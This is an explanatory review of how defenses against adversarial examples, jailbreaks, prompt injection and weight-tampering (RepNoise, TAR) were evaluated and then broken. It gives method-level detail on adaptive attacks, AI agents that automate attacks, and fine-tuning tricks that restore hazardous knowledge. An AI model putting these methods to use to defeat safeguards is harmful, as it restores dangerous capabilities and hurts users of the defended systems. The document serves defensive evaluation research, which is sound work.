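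5. Raising the distortion limit does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under the lower limit is still allowed under the higher one, and many more become available. Mądry and colleagues note that once an attacker can change each color value by more than 0.5, every image can become the same uniform gray.

These signs show that the attack missed adversarial examples it should have found, so the accuracy measured under that attack is not evidence of robustness. They don't prove that the defense is weak. An attack that shows none of the five signs may still have failed, since Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not cover every case of masked gradients. Similar logic applies to attacks that fine-tune a model's weights. An attacker with a budget of 1,000 fine-tuning steps can stop after 500, so a larger budget should never make the best attack worse.

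### Why adversarial training held

The two defenses without obfuscated gradients both train the network on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues, who proposed the more successful one, state the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack on an input. The outer minimum is the defender's choice of weights that keep the average loss over the images low under that attack. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, Mądry and colleagues ran a seven-step attack on the current network, then took an ordinary training step on the altered images with their correct labels. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet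 the theorem's conditions, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

The method adds nothing to the network that could block a gradient, and its results pass the checks above. Accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps, and 45.8% under 20 steps. It was 64.2% under a seven-step attack computed on a separately trained copy, so white-box access helped the attacker, as it should. Mądry and colleagues also attacked each of five test images from 100,000 random starting points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that gradient methods are unlikely to find a much more damaging change to an image, though a rare one could still exist.

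Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network below the claimed level, and they report 47% at a distortion of 0.031. The other method, cascade adversarial training, also withstood their attacks, but its designers had claimed much less. Its accuracy was about 15% at half that distortion, compared with over 70% for the Mądry network.

Adversarial training works only as well as the attack used to generate its training images. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with a one-step attack at the full distortion, it learned to handle the narrow range of images that attack produces but was not robust to the many-step version.

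### What it costs and where it stops working

Robust models are less accurate on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. On unaltered images, the robust models averaged 87.5%, 12 points below the best ordinary model and about 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Under attack, they averaged 53.4%.

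The method also needs larger networks and much more computation. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against a strong attack may learn nothing and give every image the same label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual ten-step attack multiplies the computation in each training step by nine.

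The network mostly learns to resist the kind of change it trained on. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested a leading model that had trained against small changes to every color value. The model kept 67.8% accuracy against those changes, but only about 10% when the attack was instead limited to changes that summed to 12 or less. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so changing each by 0.031 adds up to about 96. The second attack made a much smaller total change but could concentrate it on a few pixels. Training against several kinds of change at once helps against the second attack but reduces accuracy against the first. One such model kept 40% accuracy against the limited sum, but only 36% against small changes everywhere.

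### The record in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy when an attacker can change each color value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. In April 2026 a model by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first, with 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on ordinary images. An undefended network scores 0% under attack. The 2018 entry by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, less than two points below the figure they originally reported, despite years of better attacks.

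Most of the progress has come from refining and scaling up adversarial training. The top model was trained on 300 million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that scale alone will achieve much more. They estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips, and that accuracy would level off near 90% no matter how much compute was used.

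The test itself accounts for part of that ceiling. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed some so much that the original label no longer fitted. A limit of 8/255 is supposed to keep the content of a picture intact, but attacks on a robust network sometimes change it within that limit.

Obfuscated gradients haven't gone away either. RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. Adding the MeanSparse component to the top model raised its AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack using BPDA lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the score without MeanSparse. Adding MeanSparse to an earlier model raised its score from 71.07% to 72.08%, and BPDA lowered it to 68.94%. Another add-on scored 71.28% under AutoAttack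 but only 64.20% against adversarial images generated on the underlying network. Bunzel still names MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%.

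## Thirteen defenses that had been tested adaptively, and the evaluation rules that followed

After 2018, researchers increasingly tried to break their own defenses before proposing them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defenses and found a stronger attack against every one. They needed only known techniques, better fitted to each defense.

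All thirteen had appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues chose each to illustrate a different idea, and they reported results for all of them, not just the ones they broke most thoroughly. Code was available for every defense, a clear improvement on 2017, and twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results. Three of the thirteen papers had no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks, so "nearly all" is a slight overstatement.

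Unless the table says otherwise, its percentages are accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, mostly for changes of up to about 0.031 per color value.

| Defense | What it does | Under earlier attacks | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest signals in each layer | 13.1%; 50.0% with adversarial training | 0%; 0.16% |
| The Odds Are Odd | Rejects images whose scores shift too much under random noise | detected 71.4% of attacks | detected none |
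| Generative classifiers | Scores how well each class accounts for the image | above 0% even for very large changes | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses and rebuilds the image | over 75% on MNIST with 55 pixels changed | 14.8 pixels typically enough (15 with no defense) |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network to map each class to a fixed point | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | under 5% |
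| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to rank the wrong classes differently | 48.4% (changes up to 0.01) | 0% |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks of different numerical precision | 13.5% (changes up to 0.1) | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency | Compares the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole | some attacks failed even with no limit on changes | all succeeded, with changes 12% larger than with no defense |
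| Mixup inference | Blends the image with random others | about 57% | 43.9% (42.5% with no blending) |
| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and rebuilds the image | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses a separate detector for each class | 30% and 55% (two versions) | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Rejects images that are unstable under noise or unusually hard to attack | in one test, 8.5% or 32% of attacks succeeded, depending on the loss | 0%, none detected |

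### A gradient destroyed on purpose

An ordinary network layer typically passes on its positive signals and replaces the negative ones with zero. A k-Winners-Take-All layer passes on only the $k$ largest:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $k$ is 2 and the signals are 0.90, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.10. The layer passes on 0.90, 0.52, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image swaps the two middle signals, the layer passes on 0.90, 0, 0.52 and 0. The next layer then receives a very different input, and the difference grows from layer to layer.

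As the image changes gradually, the loss therefore stays nearly flat, jumps, and stays nearly flat again. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss, they saw jumps within changes of 0.1%. The gradient gives the slope of the current flat stretch and contains no information about the jumps. Most earlier defenses had masked their gradients by accident, but this one was designed to do so. If it had worked, it would have shown that gradient masking can be a real defense.

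The designers ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps and also tried adversarial images made on a separately trained copy of the network. They considered this transfer test the strongest attack available to someone without the model. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks usually can't be used to refute a claimed accuracy of 50% or less, such as the 13.1% and 50.0% claimed here.

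Their own first attempt, a standard attack with 400 steps, found adversarial examples only by luck. They then estimated the slope over a whole neighborhood by comparing the loss at many pairs of points on opposite sides of the image:

$$g(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j \,\big[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\big]$$

Here the $\delta_j$ are random changes of typical size $\sigma$, and $M$ is the number of points, 20,000 in this case. If the loss is higher on the $+\delta_j$ side, the estimate tilts that way. A jump between the two points counts like any other difference. (The formula printed in the paper averages gradients, which would miss the jumps, but the text describes differences.)

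With 100 steps of this attack, accuracy fell to 0% for the plain network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. An adversarially trained network of the same design without k-Winners-Take-All keeps over 40% accuracy, so adding the defense removed almost all of that robustness. As with thermometer encoding in 2018, training had used an attack too weak to make the network resist a better one.

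### Losses that do not measure success

Gradient masking disrupts an attack's search. An attack can also fail when the search works perfectly, because the attacker is maximizing the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss *consistent* if higher values always mean a stronger attack.

They had initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive, but they found inconsistent losses in its evaluation. The defense uses ten detectors, one for each class in CIFAR-10. Adversarial training teaches each detector to accept genuine images of its class and reject altered images of other classes. An ordinary classifier names a class, and the system accepts the answer only if that class's detector gives a high enough score. To succeed, an attacker must make the classifier name a wrong class and make that class's detector accept the image.

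The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, then maximized $\max_{i \ne y} h_i(x')$, the highest score from any detector except the one for the true class $y$. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier now calls a picture of a cat a dog, and that a detector must score 1 to accept. The dog detector gives −1 and the truck detector gives 0.5. The attack targets the truck detector because its score is highest, and raises that score to 3. This maximum has gone up by 2.5, but the system uses the dog detector, which still scores below 1, so it rejects the image. Running the attack for longer would only raise the truck score further.

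Tramèr and colleagues fixed this by choosing a target class $t$ in advance:

$$L(x',t) = \begin{cases} z_t - \max_{i \neq t} z_i & \text{while this is below } \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

The $z_i$ are the classifier's scores and $\kappa$ is a small margin. The attack makes the classifier choose $t$, then targets only the detector for $t$. It tries all nine wrong classes as $t$ and keeps the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of normal images, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

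Another version of the defense had no separate classifier and chose the class with the highest detector score. The loss its designers used to attack it could rise when every detector's score rose by the same amount, which doesn't change the chosen class. A corrected loss cut accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training alone achieves. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so the defense probably has some robustness, but much less than its designers reported.

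Attacks sometimes succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues broke it by attacking the average of the three, even though the average doesn't always agree with the majority vote.

### Why simpler attacks did better

The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* accepts an image only if the classifier's answer stays the same under random noise but changes under a short gradient attack. When its designers attacked it, they tried to meet every condition at once with a four-term loss. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the term for fooling the classifier dominated the others. They made an ordinary, high-confidence adversarial image, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10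 fell to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

Every term added to an attack's loss function needs a weight, can conflict with the other terms and may contain a bug. A simple attack is easier to fix because the tester has fewer possible explanations to rule out when it fails.

The original test of ensemble diversity used an attack with ten small steps and measured 48.4% accuracy. The researchers first tripled the step size, which cut accuracy to 26%, and then ran the attack for longer. Accuracy fell to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250, and further steps made no difference. That 10% could easily have passed for the true figure, but an attack can stop improving long before it has found every input that fools the model. Restarting from several random points brought accuracy down to 7%, and a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back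 toward the original, eventually brought it to 0%.

Some designers had also reused adaptive attacks that other researchers built for earlier defenses. Tramèr and colleagues object that someone can build a weak defense to stop any given attack, so surviving an attack designed for a different defense is only a sanity check.

### The checklist and the standard attacks

Much of this advice was already in the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues. The guide includes a checklist, and each item is there because it would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations. The most serious flaws include having no precise threat model, attacking only part of the defense, and not reporting accuracy on ordinary images. The checklist also turns several of the warning signs from 2018 into routine tests. More specific items include trying an attack that needs no gradients and doubling the number of steps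 to see whether the result changes.

One of the less obvious items, from Carlini and colleagues, is to combine attacks by taking the worst result on each image and averaging over the images. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools it on images 51 to 100. Each attack leaves 50% accuracy, so a paper that reports only the better one will report 50%. But an attacker can use whichever works on each image, so the real figure is 0%.

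They also warn that a useless defense could pass every item on the list, while some of the strongest defenses, including that of Mądry and colleagues, don't satisfy them all. The doubling test would have flagged the ten-step attack on ensemble diversity as too weak, but it would have passed the 250-step attack that left 10% accuracy. The checklist also calls for adapting the loss to the defense but can't specify which loss is right.

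AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks that leaves researchers with fewer choices to make. Its component attacks need little or no tuning, which guards against badly chosen settings, and they work in different ways. For one defense, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports an accuracy of 32.32% under the original attack, 8.16% under one AutoAttack component and 0.71% under another. TamperBench later applied the idea of a standard suite to attacks on weights.

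But a fixed suite can't adapt to a new defense. AutoAttack's creators had tested four of the thirteen defenses, and on two of them their attack succeeded only partly, while Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject images, as several of the thirteen do.

### Planting a weakness to test the attack

The 2019 checklist also suggests trying a new attack on a deliberately broken model. Zimmermann and colleagues developed this into a test that someone can apply to many defenses. It works on one image at a time:

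1. Make slightly altered copies of the image, some well inside the permitted distance $\epsilon$ and some exactly at it.
2. Run all of them through the defended network, stopping before the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart, and skip the image if it can't do so perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network, starting from the unaltered image.

The network now puts the original image in one class and the copies at distance $\epsilon$ in the other, so each of those copies is an adversarial example. Everything before the last layer is unchanged, including most things that could interfere with a gradient. If an attack can't find an adversarial example here, its failure on the real defense is little evidence that the defense is robust. Zimmermann and colleagues required attacks to have a success rate of at least 95% on this test.

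The planted examples must not be too easy to find, so the test also includes random changes. If random changes work as well as the attack, the result means little. Defenses with a detector also undergo a reversed test, in which the attack has to find an image that the detector *does* flag. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail one of the two tests.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen defenses, some of them also in the 2020 set. All of the original evaluations were already known to be weak or turned out to be. The test flagged eleven of them, including two for defenses that nobody had yet broken. In one of those two, the original attack found planted examples only 4% of the time, because a coding error let part of the network change during the attack. Fixing the error and using more steps raised that rate to 100% and cut the defense's accuracy from 60.15%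 to 1% or less. The other evaluation didn't account for the defense's detector, and a better attack cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two weak evaluations. EMPIR's evaluation used a sound attack but gave it the network's own answer instead of the correct label, so when the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The modified network is never wrong on the starting image, so this mistake had no effect in the test. In the other case, random changes found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder. The two-class design would probably also hide the inconsistent loss in asymmetrical adversarial training, because with only one wrong class, an attack can't be misdirected at the wrong detector.

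Passing the test therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack was good enough. A failure, like the warning signs from 2018, discredits the evaluation but doesn't prove that the defense is weak.

### A later trial of the rules

In 2024 researchers could try these tools on a new defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions of several of the network's layers using a special voting rule. Its designers had tested it with AutoAttack. They also started an attack from a blank image, with "cat" as the target and no limit on how much the image could change, and showed that it produced cat-like features, as attacks on robust networks tend to do.

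Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense from its official code. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. But the original evaluation found planted examples only 60% of the time. A plot of the loss had many sharp spikes, mostly caused by the random noise.

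They then built up an attack from known techniques. An ordinary attack with many steps cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 54.0%. Computing the attack on a version that replaced the special voting rule with a plain average cut it to 32.6%, and averaging over the randomness cut it to 27.5%. More steps, more averaging and a different loss cut it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, the final accuracy was about 14%. AutoAttack had missed most of the weakness, but the planted-example test had correctly indicated a problem. The cat-like features were a poor guide to robustness, since a network can have them without being robust.

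The first version of this re-evaluation had a serious bug. It ran the attack in stages and applied the limit on image changes to each stage separately, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. One of the defense's designers found the error. The researchers now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program, which is a sensible precaution for anyone who claims to have broken a defense.

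### Twelve language-model defenses

By then many researchers had moved on to language models and two new kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model complies despite its safety training. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while working for somebody else. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defenses against these attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests most rates were above 90%.

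The result held across very different designs. Two defenses that add reminders or markers to the prompt let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark, but more than 95% of those found by an adaptive search. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four detectors let through over 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Against a defense that compares the model's behavior with a hidden second run, attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked.

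Nasr and colleagues say that the lessons from image classifiers "seem to have been overlooked". Researchers typically tested defenses against a fixed list of old attack prompts, or ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget and without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the standard of a decade earlier.

The tests were weak partly for a technical reason, though that doesn't make their results any more informative. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but must replace whole words, so gradient attacks on text are slow and unreliable. Researchers had no standard text attack that took little compute and worked as well as the ones for images.

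Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be beaten at all, not how much computing power an attack needed. They acknowledge that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers. Their attack success rates therefore don't show whether a defense is worth deploying, though they do refute the near-zero figures.

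Changing the attack can matter more than increasing its budget. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards individually and in combination. In their main test, a guard model that screens requests and answers cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 74% to 3%, by far the best result of the seven. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded against the same guard model 19% of the time.

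### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because someone has to study each defense and find its weaknesses. The automated alternative at the time was a fixed program such as AutoAttack. AI agents can now read a defense's code, write an attack, run it and revise it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break 51 working implementations of published image defenses and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. An agent succeeded if it cut a defense's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The best agent on the real code broke 11 of the 51. A different agent did best on the exercises, breaking 18 of the 24.

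Many of the agents' failures had little to do with security. The agent that did best on the real code got only 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form, and no agent broke any of the 16 written for an obsolete version of one software library. But the best agent also got stuck on obfuscated gradients. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, the agent never worked out how to fix it, which is the skill Tramèr and colleagues had in mind.

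The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher figures. A newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defenses by itself, and a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Stronger models have appeared since, so these numbers are best read as a minimum.

Agents can also invent better general attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that started with more than 30 published attack methods for language models, then repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. Against a safety filter that OpenAI had released with open weights, the best new method succeeded on 80% of held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rates were 100% and 82%. The agents had developed that second attack on unrelated models and had not adapted it to the defense. That result shows that agents can improve standard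 attacks, which is a little different from showing that they can find a particular defense's weak point.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tests the effect of adaptation more directly by automatically tailoring prompt injections to each of ten defenses. Five of the defenses had held the success rate of fixed attacks close to the minimum, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more often against all of these except Progent. Some other defenses also gave real protection, especially those that put controls in the software around the model. Because the attack doesn't beat every defense, the results are useful for choosing between them.

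"Cannot be automated" is no longer true as a flat statement, because agents have broken some published defenses without a person designing the attack. A developer who claims robustness in 2026 has little excuse for not testing against such agents, and *Claudini* argues that this should be the minimum standard. The older warning still applies when an automated attack fails, because a defense that survives one automated attacker may fall to the next. On a subset of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a competition with more than 500 people collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favors the humans because only one of them had to succeed each time, but real attackers have the same advantage.

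An agent's failure is also more informative if it had good existing attacks to build on. Most of the progress in *Claudini* came from recombining and tuning earlier attacks. When one agent started with a single method, the best loss it reached was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library (lower is better for the attacker). Researchers have been developing attacks on inputs for more than a decade, but they have had much less time to develop attacks on weights.

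## RepNoise and TAR: two weight-level safeguards retested

In 2024 two research teams published safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning by someone who has the weights. RepNoise tries to erase a model's internal information about harmful text, and TAR trains a model against simulated attacks. Both teams released a protected model and their code, so other researchers could test exactly what the papers described. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested both safeguards and in several cases defeated them just by running the original attack a few more times.

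### RepNoise: turning harmful text into noise

Refusal training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge of harmful subjects and leaves the knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning brings the harmful behavior back. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the knowledge itself.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called its representation, and passes it to the next layer. RepNoise trains the model to minimize

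$$L_{\text{RepNoise}} = L_{\text{retain}} - \beta\, L_{\text{harm}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{noise}}$$

The first term is the loss on harmless text, so keeping it low preserves the model's ordinary abilities. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers. An attacker tries to lower it, and the minus sign makes the defender's training raise it. $L_{\text{noise}}$ measures at each layer how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms.

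Rosati and colleagues added the noise term because a model can stop producing harmful answers while its layers still contain everything needed to produce them. An answer can't contain more information about a request than the representations it comes from, so they reasoned that an attacker would have nothing to recover if those representations were pure noise.

In practice, the method compares the distribution of many representations with that of random numbers. A close match doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. An encrypted message also looks random, but anyone with the key can read it.

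In the threat model, an attacker has the weights and fine-tunes them on harmful questions and answers, and the developer can no longer intervene. The defense is viable if making the model harmful takes more training steps than the attacker can run. Rosati and colleagues claimed that RepNoise also protects against kinds of harm missing from the defender's training data, provided they come from the same distribution.

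RepNoise's developers applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, and attacked the model with two amounts of harmful data at each of three learning rates. A classifier rated the answers from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The attacks raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Without the noise term, it ended between 0.26 and 0.77, so the protection seemed to come from the noise. The developers acknowledged that higher learning rates could still break the defense.

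Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, found the first sign of weakness in RepNoise when they included it in their comparisons. They put the RepNoise model through five fine-tuning attacks and then tried a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The prompts' success rate rose from 18.8% before the attacks to an average of 74.5% afterwards.

### TAR: adversarial training for weights

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, applies the idea of adversarial training to weights. Mądry and colleagues had attacked each batch of images during training and taught the network to classify the results correctly. TAR attacks the model itself during training and adjusts the starting weights so that the attack gains less. Its main use was to unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry or computer security, and it works roughly like this:

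1. Give the model a basic unlearning safeguard, which pushes the representations of hazardous text toward random directions, much as RepNoise does.
2. Make a temporary copy and fine-tune it for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure at several points along the way how well the attack is going.
4. Change the original weights so that the same attack would do worse, while preserving performance on other text.
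5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times with different simulated attacks.

The quantity that TAR minimizes is

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\Big[L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\Big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attack has failed. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the simulated attacks, of which there were six kinds for biology. Mądry and colleagues had a maximum in that position. An average can be low even if one attack succeeds completely, and attacks outside the sample don't affect it at all.

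Step 4 requires an approximation because calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights affects the result of 64 training steps would take a great deal of computation. TAR treats the attack as if it had added a fixed amount to each weight, and applies the gradient at the attacked weights directly to the original ones. Athalye and colleagues used the same kind of shortcut against image defenses when they treated a cleaning step on the backward pass as if it had left the image unchanged.

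The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When the team simply maximized the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, and it was low again soon afterwards. They switched to maximizing entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, entropy can be at most $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$, which it reaches when every token has the same probability. After this change, the simulated attacks made no progress at any of their 64 steps.

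The attacker in this threat model has the weights and a limited computing budget, and uses only fine-tuning. The stated budget is smaller in the second version of the paper than in the first. The table gives the biology results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another small model from Meta.

| | Preprint (2024) | ICLR version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance claimed in the abstract | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
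| Example of the attacker's budget | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Number of test attacks | 28 | 26 |
| WMDP-Bio, no safeguard | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| WMDP-Bio with TAR, before attack | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| WMDP-Bio with TAR, average after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so both averages look like a success. Earlier unlearning methods ended between 57% and 66%. The basic safeguard from step 1 was similarly weak when the team tested it alone, so most of the improvement came from the simulated attacks. A second version of TAR, meant to protect refusals, was much less effective. Jailbreak prompts worked 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

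### Five runs instead of one

The RepNoise code removed randomness by leaving the training examples unshuffled and always choosing the model's most likely next token. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range they found. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an attacked model without RepNoise.

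They did the same with three of TAR's original attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third brought WMDP-Bio accuracy back to about 45%. For each attack, the best of five reruns brought accuracy above 60%, not far below the undefended model's.

Choosing the best of five runs is fair because an attacker can also do four more runs and keep the best model. If a single run had a hypothetical 30% chance of success, five runs would give at least one success with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. Lucky guessing can't explain the result either, because WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions and a guessing model's score typically varies by only about 1.2 percentage points.

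Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, later traced part of the problem to the software they had used, which replaced the random seeds they chose with a default. They explain that their original tests therefore used only data orders that had appeared in TAR's training.

### Errors in the attack code

Rosati and colleagues had written their own training program for the attack, and it contained a mistake. Such programs pad shorter texts with meaningless tokens so that texts of different lengths can be processed together. This one calculated the loss on the padding and the attacker's questions as well as the answers, so part of each training step went into predicting text the attacker doesn't need the model to produce.

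When Qi and colleagues corrected this and used a standard trainer, the attacks became more consistent and made the RepNoise model as harmful as the undefended one. The standard trainer also made attacks on TAR more reliable. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that attacks often fail because of a fixable mistake. A team testing its own defense has little reason to suspect such a mistake when an attack fails.

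About three quarters of the RepNoise test questions (75.3%) also appeared in the data that both the defender and the attacker had trained on, so it is hard to say which side the overlap helped. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with separate data and separate questions, and RepNoise again made no significant difference.

### Very large gradients at the start

Qi and colleagues also tried to find out why some attacks on TAR had failed. They plotted the loss and gradient size during fine-tuning. In the original attacks, the gradients were extremely large for the first few steps, and the loss rose sharply. The researchers suspect that these gradients changed the weights enough to wreck the model.

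A case with one weight shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{a}{2}w^2$, so the attacker wants to bring $w$ to zero. The gradient is $aw$, and one step with learning rate $\alpha$ gives

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha a w = (1 - \alpha a)\,w$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $a = 1$, each step multiplies $w$ by 0.9, and it shrinks steadily toward zero. If the slope is a hundred times steeper, with $a = 100$, each step multiplies $w$ by −9. The attacker jumps past the target and lands nine times farther away. Cutting $\alpha$ to 0.001 restores the factor of 0.9. (Real attacks use more elaborate update rules that rescale the gradient, but their steps can also be too long for a steep slope.)

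Qi and colleagues therefore kept the first steps small by increasing the learning rate more gradually. They also lowered it again later. The spike in the loss largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack recovered most of the WMDP-Bio accuracy every time. It used about $9 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, the same as the original attack. The result fits their explanation, but because they made both changes together, it doesn't isolate the first steps as the cause.

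The scores in the ICLR version are also consistent with this. One of TAR's own test attacks left WMDP-Bio accuracy at 25%, but the same attack with a tenth of the learning rate raised it to 60%.

This resembles the exploding gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in image defenses, but it was easier to overcome. Attackers of those defenses needed an approximate gradient or a different set of variables to optimize. An attacker facing TAR can still reduce the loss by following the ordinary gradient, and only has to take smaller steps. In both cases, an attack failed although a similar one would have worked.

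The original paper contained other evidence that the model was breaking instead of resisting. In one attack in the preprint, the loss stayed at 7 or above for all 1,000 steps. A loss of 7 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. A model that lacked only hazardous knowledge would do far better, because it could still predict grammar and common words. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR kept accuracy on hazardous subjects low after an attack, accuracy on other subjects was also low. They consider this acceptable because they see preserving the model's usefulness as the attacker's problem.

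That position is reasonable, and a safeguard that reliably ruined the model whenever someone tampered with it would be valuable. But TAR's protection seems to have depended on attackers using too large a step size, which they can simply reduce.

### Knowledge that returned by itself

Both methods aimed to remove information. Qi and colleagues tested whether they had succeeded, reasoning that if a model has really lost some knowledge, training on data that doesn't contain that knowledge can't bring it back.

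Two experiments fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples. One used examples that taught the model to adopt an obedient persona, and the other used ordinary questions and answers that earlier research had identified as especially likely to weaken safeguards. Both largely restored the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions, using less than half the computation of the larger original attacks.

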